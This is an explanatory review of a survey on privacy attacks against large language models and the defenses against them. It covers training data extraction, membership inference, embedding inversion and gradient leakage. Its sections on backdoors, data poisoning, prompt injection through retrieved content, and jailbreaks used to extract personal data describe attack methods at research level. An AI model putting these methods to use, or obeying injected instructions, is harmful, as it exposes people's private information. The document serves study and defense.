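# Haoran Li and Yangqiu Song's survey of privacy attacks and defenses for large language models

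## What the survey is and how it sorts privacy attacks

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, much of it copied from the internet. These collections contain people's names, email addresses and phone numbers, and users type more private information into the chatbots. *Privacy in Large Language Models*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), surveys how attackers can obtain this information. The authors set out to sort the known attacks by what each one assumes the attacker can see or control, to describe the main defenses and their limits, and to point out questions that researchers had neglected.

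Haoran Li, the first author, was then a doctoral student of Yangqiu Song, the last author, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Yulin Chen and Jinglong Luo, both of the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, contributed equally with Li. Members of the group had already published three papers on privacy attacks, all of which the survey includes in its classification. In 2022 Li, Song and a co-author showed that a simple neural network can infer speakers' personal traits from a chatbot's internal states. The other two papers, both from 2023, presented a method for reconstructing whole sentences from a model's numerical representation of them and a study of how to get personal information out of ChatGPT and Microsoft's New Bing.

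Li and colleagues posted the first version, which had eight authors, on the preprint server arXiv on 16 October 2023, and a much larger second version, with twelve authors, on 30 September 2024. No journal version seems to exist. The second version uses an Association for Computing Machinery template, which makes it look like a journal article, but the article number in its page headings, 111, is the template's placeholder. Li's web page still listed the survey as a preprint in May 2025, and the arXiv entry had no journal reference in January 2026. Li also co-wrote a journal survey with Luo, Zhang and colleagues, *Cryptography-based privacy-preserving large language models*, which is easy to confuse with this one but is a separate work on encryption.

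### The terms the scheme needs

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from a huge general collection of text. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training it on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose, such as a hospital's records or a company's correspondence. At each step in both stages, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would affect its error on the current batch of text. The gradient depends on that text and so carries information about it. An embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text, also carries information about the text. Search systems often store embeddings in place of the words.

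Models also store some of their training text more or less word for word, which researchers call memorization. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, cite experiments in which GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Memorization increases with model size and with how often a passage recurs in the data, and longer prompts reveal more of the memorized text.

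Much of the worry concerns personally identifiable information (PII). *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) defines PII as any data that can identify a specific individual, including names, phone numbers, fingerprints, and details that identify someone only in combination.

Li and colleagues name three privacy concerns. A model may expose personal information from its training data. The company that runs the model usually keeps logs of what users type for some time, and in sensitive fields those logs can hold private conversations. Even if the company has removed users' names, someone may identify them by combining harmless-looking remarks from several conversations, which Li and colleagues call re-identification.

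### Sorting by what the attacker can reach

The survey's central table lists each attack's name, the stage at which it happens, and what the attacker can access. The original uses symbols for the attacker's access, while the version below uses words and adds a column for the attacker's aim. An "auxiliary dataset" is text the attacker already holds, which in most of the attacks is assumed to resemble the victim's data.

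| Stage | What the attacker can reach | Attack | What the attacker is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model and its training data | Backdoor | A model that misbehaves at a secret signal |
| Training (first version), inference (second version) | The model, its training data and the prompt | Prompt injection | A model that obeys the attacker's instructions |
| Inference | The model's answers | Training data extraction | Memorized text |
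| Inference | Answers, confidence scores, auxiliary dataset | Membership inference | Whether a given text was in the training data |
| Inference | Answers, embeddings, auxiliary dataset | Attribute inference | Particular private facts in the text behind an embedding |
| Inference | Answers, embeddings, auxiliary dataset | Embedding inversion | The whole text behind an embedding |
| Inference | Answers, gradients, auxiliary dataset | Gradient leakage | The training text behind a gradient |
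| Other | Answers | Prompt extraction | An application's hidden instructions |
| Other | Answers, auxiliary dataset | Adversarial attack | Wrong output from a slightly altered input |
| Other | Answers, word probabilities, auxiliary dataset | Stealing of decoding settings | The operator's rules for choosing each next word |
| Other | The system around the model | Side channel | Mainly stronger membership inference |

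"Inference" here means the stage at which people use a finished model. The table in the survey's first version has no row for prompt extraction, so the entry above is based on the survey's text. Companies treat as trade secrets both the hidden instructions of their applications and the decoding settings, which take effort to tune.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker exploits the way the components around a deployed model work. These components filter the model's training data, prepare its inputs, and screen users' queries and the model's answers. For example, if an output filter suppresses passages copied from the training data, the attacker can learn from each suppression that the passage was in that data.

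In the middle rows, the attacker's access expands from answers alone to embeddings and gradients. Li and colleagues expect an attacker to recover a few memorized passages from answers, but the exact text from an embedding or a gradient. This arrangement is most useful to someone deciding which attacks to worry about. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' notes and lets outsiders see only its answers, training data extraction is a direct concern. Embedding inversion becomes a concern only if the hospital sends embeddings to an outside search service, and gradient leakage matters if the hospital trains the model jointly with other hospitals by exchanging gradients (federated learning).

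The symbols in the access column don't distinguish between attacks that require changing something and attacks that only require reading it. An attacker who plants a backdoor must be able to change the training data or the model, whereas one who inverts an embedding only has to read the embedding.

### Backdoors and prompt injection

Backdoors are an odd topic for a survey of privacy. An attacker plants one in a model during training, and the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, perhaps an unusual phrase or a certain writing style, that makes it produce the output the attacker chose. Li and colleagues distinguish this from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with part of the training data to mislead the model. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker can also publish a tampered model, either pre-trained or fine-tuned, and wait for others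 to build on it.

The survey includes backdoors because someone could plant one in a commercial model to make it reveal private information. That is a fair worry, though the survey's examples mostly concern other harms. Schuster and colleagues (2021), for instance, poisoned the training data of two code-suggestion systems to make them recommend insecure code. Other papers in this group aim to cause wrong classifications or degraded answers.

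In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text a model receives, and the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. This attack is more closely tied to privacy. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) used simple instructions to make models disclose their hidden prompts and abandon their assigned task. Once a model can search the web or open files, an attacker can plant instructions in the material it retrieves instead of typing them in, and the application may hold the user's data. Li and colleagues report a test by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which 31 of 36 applications built on language models were open to prompt injection.

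The survey's first version treats prompt injection as a kind of backdoor attack on a model's ability to follow instructions, which is probably why it puts the attack in the training stage. That placement was wrong for most cases, since an attacker can inject a prompt into a finished model without taking part in its training. The second version moves the attack to the inference stage, but its table still lists training data among the things the attacker can access. That entry may be left over from the first version, but two of the six papers the first version cites in that row, by Wan and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues, do study poisoned training data. The row therefore seems to have mixed two kinds of attack from the start.

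### What the second version adds

Li and colleagues said they revised the survey to cover newer papers and add privacy research on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The first version had only one sentence on attacks against such models. The survey now covers more than 200 papers. The revision also adds a defense called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen data. A section on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their data, now covers cryptography more broadly. It gives more space to homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while they stay encrypted.

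The other large addition concerns attacks through the prompt. In 2023 the authors wrote that there was little work on preventing prompt injection. A year later they described a group of defenses against it and included a longer section on defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request its safety training would make it refuse. Research on chatbot security grew quickly that year and the survey grew with it, which made an existing problem in the classification more visible.

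### Where the scheme strains

The lack of a separate row for jailbreaks is a problem. Li and colleagues discuss them under training data extraction, which is right for some papers, such as Li's own work using jailbreaks to obtain personal information from ChatGPT. Many of the others have a different purpose. Zou and colleagues (2023) automated the search for prompts that make a model agree to any kind of harmful request. Wei and colleagues (2023) asked why safety training fails and found that a model's safety goals can conflict with its other goals, and that safety training may not cover every area in which the model is capable. Shen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks from four online platforms and tried them on six models. Privacy violations were only one of the forbidden scenarios they tested.

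Extraction is an aim, and a jailbreak is one technique an attacker may use to pursue it. The table has only one column for the attack's name, so it puts both in the same row, and anyone who counts the papers in that row will overestimate the evidence on training data leaks. At least in the first version, the stage column also misplaces gradient leakage under inference, although the gradients come from training.

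Smith and colleagues, whose survey dates from the same month as the first version of Li and colleagues' survey, avoid the first of these problems by covering only three attacks (membership inference, attribute inference and extraction). They leave out backdoors and prompt injection. For each paper they record the phase whose data was attacked, the model's architecture, and whether the attacker had white-box access, meaning a full view of the model's internals, or black-box access, meaning its outputs only. This last distinction is too coarse to help much, because all but one of the 25 papers in their table involve black-box access, and they count embeddings and word probabilities as black-box outputs along with plain answers. Li and colleagues separate these, which is an advantage of their scheme. However, their table puts "pre-training or fine-tuning data" in one cell, while Smith and colleagues'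 phase column separates the two. The difference matters because Smith and colleagues judge membership inference a low threat to pre-training data and a serious one to fine-tuning data, which is more likely to contain private records.

Miranda and colleagues wrote their survey, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, more for people who build models. They group the attacks into four classes, which are training data extraction, membership inference, inversion and model stealing, and threats at inference time. They divide the solutions into measures that act on the data, such as anonymization, and those that act on the model, and they list available software. Someone who already knows which threat they face will find a remedy faster there, but the table by Li and colleagues is better for working out which threats apply.

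The most serious gap in Li and Song's table is re-identification, which has no row even though it is the third concern their survey lists. Attribute inference doesn't cover it, because the survey uses that term for reading private facts off an embedding, not for guessing them from ordinary text. Smith and colleagues use the term more loosely and include a test in which GPT-4, Claude and other models inferred personal attributes from Reddit text. Li and Song's table covers users' logged inputs only slightly better, since the attacks on embeddings can apply to them but no row deals with the logs themselves. *SoK* (2025), a later survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", similarly criticizes most surveys for concentrating on training data and overlooking users' interactions with a model. Its four headings are training data, user prompts, outputs, and agents, meaning models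 that carry out tasks by themselves.

This gap reflects an assumption that privacy attacks are aimed at the model, which contains or processes the secret. Attackers can also use a model as a tool. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy* (2025), warned that models can infer private facts from "seemingly normal, harmless data", and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) calls for research on large-scale privacy attacks that adversaries carry out using LLM systems. Such an attacker needs ordinary access to a model and some text by or about the targeted person, so classifying attackers by their access to the model gives very little idea of how much harm they can do.

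## How private text is recovered from model outputs and embeddings

### Training data extraction

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can attempt training data extraction, which means sending prompts to try to get the model to repeat text it memorized. Li and colleagues call this the most practical and impactful attack on training data, because the attacker needs only the access an ordinary user has. Carlini and colleagues (2021) were the first to examine it, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When prompted with the words that came just before someone's details in the training text, GPT-2 sometimes produced the person's email address, phone number or location.

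The standard test today works in much the same way. Researchers take a training passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran a version of this test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and a version with 160 million parameters completed 2.7%. Running such a test requires already having the training text, so the percentages measure how much a model could reveal, not how much an outsider would find.

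Estimates of how much training text models memorize vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a range of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. One difficulty is that many tests look only at the model's single most likely continuation, whereas a real attacker can ask again. If a model produces a passage with probability q on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

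1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of outputting a passage on each attempt, the passage will probably not appear in a single test, but an attacker who tries 230 times has a 90% chance of getting it.

Some attacks try to recover whole books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues report rebuilding a heavily memorized book from Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, by prompting it with one short passage. Ahmed and colleagues tried four commercial models that had safeguards against such copying. Counting only long, nearly exact stretches, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The attack worked on Claude and GPT-4.1 only after a jailbreak. The settings differed between models,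 so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

These results are limited evidence about privacy because the researchers mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized. A bestseller probably occurs many times in the training data, while a private person's phone number may occur only once. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues confirmed in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) that repetition makes personal data easier to extract. Still, the results show that the safeguards of 2025 did not reliably stop models from revealing memorized text.

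Even an exact match may not come from memory, since a good model can finish many sentences it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its public training data and on similar passages from entries written too late to be included. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore just good prediction.

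Their remedy is to judge each suspected passage against N comparable passages that the model cannot have seen. If the model generates k of these at least as readily as the suspected one, then

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high, p is 0.001, which is good evidence of memorization provided the comparison passages really are similar. The test can also detect memorization that no attacker could exploit. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the threshold for memorization was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorized, yet nobody would ever see the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to call text "extractable" only if the model has memorized it and is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

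### Email addresses: memory or guesswork?

It is especially hard to tell whether a model has recalled or predicted an email address, because so many addresses follow a rule. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT people's names and tried to obtain their email addresses. They used two groups of addresses from the Enron dataset, a public collection of about half a million emails from the energy company's staff. One group had 88 addresses that occur often in the dataset and have the company's domain, and the other had 100 rarer ones from other domains. They also used the addresses of 50 computer science professors.

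Direct questions recovered none of the 88 frequent addresses as a final answer, although the correct address appeared among five answers for seven of them. The best method, a jailbreak followed by a majority vote over five answers, recovered 52 (59%). It recovered none of the 100 rarer addresses and two of the professors' addresses (4%). The researchers also tried to recover 350 phone numbers and got none in full.

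ChatGPT may have guessed many of the 52 addresses rather than remembered them. Most of the frequent addresses have a form like firstname.lastname@company.com, so anyone who knows the rule can work them out from the names, and the researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have done so. Its failures also suggest guessing, since it recovered almost no addresses that didn't follow a rule. But the regular addresses were also the frequent ones, and repetition helps memorization. ChatGPT did reproduce one long Enron email word for word, which suggests the dataset was in its training data but doesn't show that it remembered any particular address. The 59% is best taken as an upper limit on memory. A test on Enron employees whose addresses were never published would have helped to separate memory from guesswork.

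The same study also tested Microsoft's New Bing, which combined a version of ChatGPT with web search. When asked directly, New Bing gave correct email addresses for 47 of the 50 professors and correct phone numbers for 24. It apparently found most of them on the professors' own web pages, so web search may be a greater privacy risk than memorization for people whose details are online.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested the guesswork explanation in 32 languages. They measured how much of each email address or phone number the prompt already contained, by dividing the length of the longest string it shared with the prompt by its total length. For their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, this overlap averaged 90% when the model completed an email address correctly and 50% when it failed. Many of the correct phone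 numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the overlap was below 50%, almost no completions were correct.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the leakage of personal information. That is probably right for the kind of test they examined, but their filter is strict. If a model has memorized jane.doe@company.com and the prompt mentions Jane Doe, the filter discards that case along with the guesses. They avoided this problem in another test by asking the models to list email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. Very few of the results were genuine. However, these models learned from a broad crawl of the web, where most people's addresses are probably rare. A model trained on something like the Enron emails, where the same addresses recur in many messages, might well leak more.

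Memorization and learned patterns may also combine to leak private text. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) compared addresses with the same first name and found that a model was more likely to reveal those that shared letter sequences with text used later in its training. Whether one person's address leaks may therefore depend partly on other people's data.

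### Membership inference

Membership inference reveals only whether a given text was in the training data, but even that can be sensitive. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on the notes of cancer patients, knowing that someone's notes were included reveals their diagnosis.

In the survey, C(f, x, y) is the confidence with which model f outputs text y when given x, and attackers use it as evidence. For a language model, it can be calculated as the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of y in turn. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that y was in the training data whenever C is high. This guess is often wrong because models are also confident about ordinary sentences they haven't seen.

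A likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this by asking which of two explanations better fits the model's behavior. Let ℓ be the model's error on the text, which is low when its confidence is high. The attacker calculates

Λ = Pr(ℓ | the text was in the training data) / Pr(ℓ | it was not)

and guesses "in" if Λ is well above 1. To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, some with the text and some without, and compares their errors. An ordinary sentence gives low error in both groups, so its ratio stays near 1.

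Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether membership inference attacks work on large pre-trained models. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Several studies had reported values around 0.8, but their non-members were texts written after the model's training ended, so an attack could score well just by telling old text from new. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that in fairer tests the attacks often did barely better than chance.

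Those attacks used little compute and no reference models, so stronger attacks might have succeeded. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. The likelihood-ratio attack clearly beat chance, but under normal training conditions its best AUC was 0.699, and against the largest model it reached only 0.553. Few attackers would have the resources to achieve even that. The attack worked better when the model made repeated passes over its training data. With a model of 140 million parameters, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers often make several passes over a small collection when they fine-tune, which fits Smith and colleagues' view that membership inference threatens fine-tuning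 data much more than pre-training data.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference attacks work on large models if the attacker tests many documents together, because the weak signals from each add up. This could help a publisher find out whether a company trained a model on its archive, but it is of little use when the attacker has only one record about a person.

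Li and colleagues suggest using membership inference to check extracted text. If a model outputs y and its confidence C(f, x, y) is high, then y is likely to be training data. This is a reasonable first filter, but it seems too simple in light of later evidence. Hayes and colleagues ran an experiment in which half of all texts were members, and examined the 1,000 that their attack ranked as most likely to be members. Only 713 were, even though the attack used reference models, which a plain confidence check does not. High confidence therefore needs to be checked with the kind of comparison with unseen text that Cooper and colleagues recommend.

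A high membership score also doesn't mean that an attacker can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest had roughly a one in 100,000 chance of being extracted per attempt, so by the formula given earlier, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

An attacker can also learn whether a record is among the documents a model looks up when answering, even if the model never trained on them. In one attack that Makhlouf and colleagues reproduced, the attacker submits part of a record and checks how closely the answer matches the rest. The attack's success depended strongly on the dataset. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend that operators of such systems test for this leak first.

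### From embeddings back to sentences

An attacker who obtains embeddings, perhaps from a search company's database, only has to decode them, regardless of what a model memorized. In attribute inference, the attacker trains a small classifier to predict chosen facts from an embedding, such as the writer's occupation. The survey reports that Li's group did this for more than 4,000 attributes. The attacker must choose the facts beforehand and needs labeled examples of them. Embedding inversion recovers the text itself, along with any fact it contains.

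Early inversion attacks recovered only an unordered set of words. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) give the example of "Alice likes Bob", where an attacker who recovers all three words still cannot tell who likes whom. A set also does not record when a word is repeated, and in practice these attacks mostly returned words like "the" and "to".

Li, Xu and Song's attack writes out a sentence instead. The attacker cannot look inside the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, but can send it text and see what comes back. The attacker collects sentences of their own and obtains the embedding f(x) of each sentence x. They then train a decoder, a model that generates text word by word (here GPT-2), to turn f(x) back into x. An extra layer resizes the embedding if necessary, and the decoder receives it in the position where the first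 token would normally go. The words of the sentence, w₀, w₁ and so on up to wᵤ₋₁, follow. Training minimizes the loss

L = − Σ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the words. The loss is small when the decoder gives a high probability to each correct next word, given the embedding and the words before it. To invert a stolen embedding, the attacker feeds it in and lets the decoder choose a first word, then a second, until it signals the end of the sentence. The result can't always be exact, because the encoder blends the representations of all the words into one, and different sentences can end up with the same embedding.

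Li, Xu and Song attacked five encoders, using small talk from the PersonaChat dataset and Wikipedia-based questions and sentences from the QNLI dataset. They scored the recovered words by F1, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of original words recovered. In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the five encoders, with the better of two older attacks as the baseline.

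| Dataset | Experiment | Generative attack | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | Original, 2023 | 53–63% | 36–41% |
| PersonaChat | Replication, 2025 | 53–63% | 50–57% |
| QNLI | Original, 2023 | 34–37% | 30–34% |
| QNLI | Replication, 2025 | 32–36% | 35–39% |

In the replication, the generative attack performed almost exactly as first reported, but the baseline did far better than it had originally. It trailed the generative attack by only 3 to 9 points on PersonaChat and beat it on QNLI for every encoder. The replicators could not fully explain the change, though they noticed that the baseline settings in the original code differed from those in the paper. The original comparison clearly overstated the generative attack's improvement over the baseline, at least by this measure.

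F1 is a poor measure of harm, however, because it gives "the" the same weight as a surname. The original claim holds up well for names of people, places and organizations. In the replication, the generative attack recovered 26% to 51% of these names on PersonaChat, while neither older attack reached 2%. On QNLI, it recovered 12% to 17%, while the older attacks recovered at most 3%.

The gap between the two datasets suggests treating the higher figures with caution. The attacker's decoder trained on sentences from the same dataset as the victim's, and PersonaChat contains only 1,425 different names, against 46,567 in QNLI, so the decoder had probably seen most of the PersonaChat names in training. When Li, Xu and Song inverted the embedding of a question about the population of Fresno, the decoder usually produced a question about a city's population but got the city wrong seven times out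 of ten. An attacker without similar text would probably do worse, and Li and Song's survey includes doubts about how realistic the attacks' assumptions are.

Tragoudaras and colleagues also argue that embeddings leak the encoder's own training data. They took Wikipedia sentences that the encoders had trained on, removed the names, and embedded what was left. The attacker's decoder favored the true names over plausible substitutes when given that embedding, but showed almost no preference without it. This evidence is weak because they did not test sentences the encoders had never seen, and the true name may simply fit the rest of a sentence better than the substitute does.

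Newer attacks need less preparation. Vec2Text, by Morris and colleagues (2023), which the survey rates as the best inversion method of its time, repeatedly corrects a draft of the text but must keep querying the victim's encoder to do so. For *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), researchers trained a correction model in advance, using artificial examples made with their own encoder. The model can improve rough reconstructions from other encoders without further queries, even if those encoders did not exist when it was trained. A company therefore cannot expect much protection from switching to a new or obscure encoder.

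## The defenses: differential privacy, federated learning, encrypted computation and unlearning

Li and colleagues review four general defenses, which protect different people. Differential privacy and unlearning protect people whose details are in a model's training data. Federated learning lets organizations train a model together without handing over their records. Encrypted computation mainly hides users' prompts from the company that runs the model. One defense rarely substitutes for another. For example, a hospital that encrypts its prompts can still receive an answer containing a phone number that the model memorized.

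### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in at most one record, and a procedure M that involves some randomness, such as a training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter protection. The other number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for exceeding the limit that ε sets.

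Suppose a model trained without a certain patient's record would give some answer with probability 1%. If ε = 1, adding the record can raise this to at most 2.7% (plus δ), because e is about 2.7, and if ε = 2, the limit is 7.4%. If ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. Applying the inequality to the chance of not getting the answer lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still very weak.

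Developers usually obtain the guarantee with a modified training procedure called DP-SGD. At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient g for each one.
2. It clips each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that no example's gradient is longer than a fixed limit C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
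4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the model.

The survey's first version mentions only the noise added to gradients, but clipping the gradients matters just as much. Without clipping, an unusual record could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide.

The survey sorts the uses of differential privacy into four groups. The first is pre-training, though the survey's examples involve small models such as BERT. The second is fine-tuning a public model on sensitive data. The third is prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and privately trains only a short string of numbers placed before each input. This takes less computation when the model is very large. The fourth is using a privately trained model to write synthetic text that replaces the original records. This text needs no further protection, because later processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

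Li and colleagues have two complaints. The first is that ε describes a worst case. They write that differential privacy assumes an adversary who can manipulate all the training data, which real attackers usually can't do. In fact, the definition doesn't mention an adversary. It requires the inequality to hold for every pair of neighboring datasets, so the guarantee covers even someone who chose all the other records, or who wrote the record in question but doesn't know whether the training run included it.

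The complaint is sound in practice, since a developer can infer little from ε about what a realistic attack would achieve. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), a budget of ε = 8 protected a fine-tuned model against membership inference as well as the strictest budget tested, although in theory it guarantees almost nothing. But such a test covers only the attacks it includes, so anyone worried about a better attack still needs the worst-case bound.

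The second complaint is that differential privacy reduces utility. Li and colleagues wrote that developers mostly applied it to fairly small models and simple tasks, and that performance usually fell when the tasks became complicated. The point about model size is out of date. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters using differential privacy, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), and in 2025 it released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model pre-trained privately from scratch. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2, with δ around one in ten billion. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Such large batches help because the added noise doesn't grow with the batch, so dividing by the batch size reduces the noise in each update.

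| Test | VaultGemma 1B (private) | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training leaves a model about five years behind non-private ones. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training methods. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pre-training.

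When Sinha and colleagues ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages, VaultGemma completed none of them, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model completed some. However, the formal guarantee covers a single sequence, not a person. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By the usual rule for groups of records, seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of up to 14, which is practically no guarantee. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a phone number that appears on many web pages.

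Benchmarks may also understate how much differential privacy harms accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too new for its pre-training data. They had the model write articles on these topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, so the stricter model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new topics. The loss was smaller on science topics, which its pre-training data partly covered.

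Under the privacy guarantee, a model should not learn a fact that occurs in only one record, but the models in this experiment made up false claims instead of leaving such facts out. *LLM-CEG* reports that private fine-tuning improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 180 to about 120. However, the non-private model in that comparison was easy to beat because it had memorized nearly all its training data. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models often had better perplexity but got more facts wrong. The survey's complaint about utility therefore still holds for work that depends on facts, such as summarizing patients' records.

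### Federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each participant, or client. Each client computes a gradient on its own text and returns it. If there are N clients with gradients g₁ to g_N, the server updates the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ − λ (g₁ + … + g_N) / N

where λ sets the size of the step. The text never leaves the client, but the gradient does, and an attacker may be able to work back from it to the text.

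Most research on this attack, called gradient leakage, assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but tries to reconstruct what the clients wrote. The basic method is to guess a text, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient matches the real one. This often yields the right words in the wrong order. To fix the order, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, also swapped and moved words, keeping changes that improved a score combining how well the gradient matched and how probable the text was under GPT-2. Their attack recovered up to five times as many correct word pairs as earlier ones, though only from small batches.

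In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced an attack called FILM. A language model has an embedding for each word in its vocabulary, and in the models they attacked, only the embeddings of words in the training batch had nonzero gradients. The attacker can therefore read the batch's words from the gradients and use the language model itself to arrange them into a likely sentence. FILM recovered large parts of a sentence from batches of up to 128 sentences. They also found a simple defense, starting from a public model and leaving its word embeddings unchanged during training. Federated fine-tuning usually does this anyway, according to *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), so FILM is probably not much of a threat to it.

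A malicious server can do more by altering the parameters of the model it sends to clients, as *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) showed. Some of the alterations made the gradient store the vectors for individual words in separate places. Another copied part of the first word's vector into the vectors of all the other words in the same passage, which let the attacker sort the words by passage afterward. The attack recovered thousands of tokens, even from an update averaged over several users. It can take a single round, after which the server goes back to sending honest parameters, leaving little trace. *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* (Chu, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) targeted only the sensitive passages in order to attack updates averaged over far more data.

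Li and colleagues conclude that simple federated schemes do not provide the privacy claimed for them. Later work on larger models supports this conclusion. The attack in *TIGER*, by Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), works because some of a model's gradients are mixtures of the vectors for the client's tokens. If the batch has fewer tokens than those vectors have dimensions, the gradient restricts where the true vectors can lie, and the attacker adjusts a guess until it fits. From Gemma 3 4B, the attack recovered a single 16-token passage with a word-overlap score of 98.8%. Adding noise to the gradient lowered the score to 71.1% at the highest level tested. With eight passages in the batch, the noise lowered it from 92.2% to 19.4%.

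Kalikman and colleagues overstate their result when they describe these as the first successful reconstructions against a defense based on differential privacy. They added noise without the clipping that DP-SGD requires, so the experiment has no ε. They also stopped at a noise level of 0.001, although their test showed that the model's accuracy hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01. A defender could apparently add up to ten times as much noise with little loss of accuracy, and the paper doesn't show whether the attack would still work. It does show that a little noise is not enough, even though that noise completely stopped DAGER, the best earlier attack of this kind.

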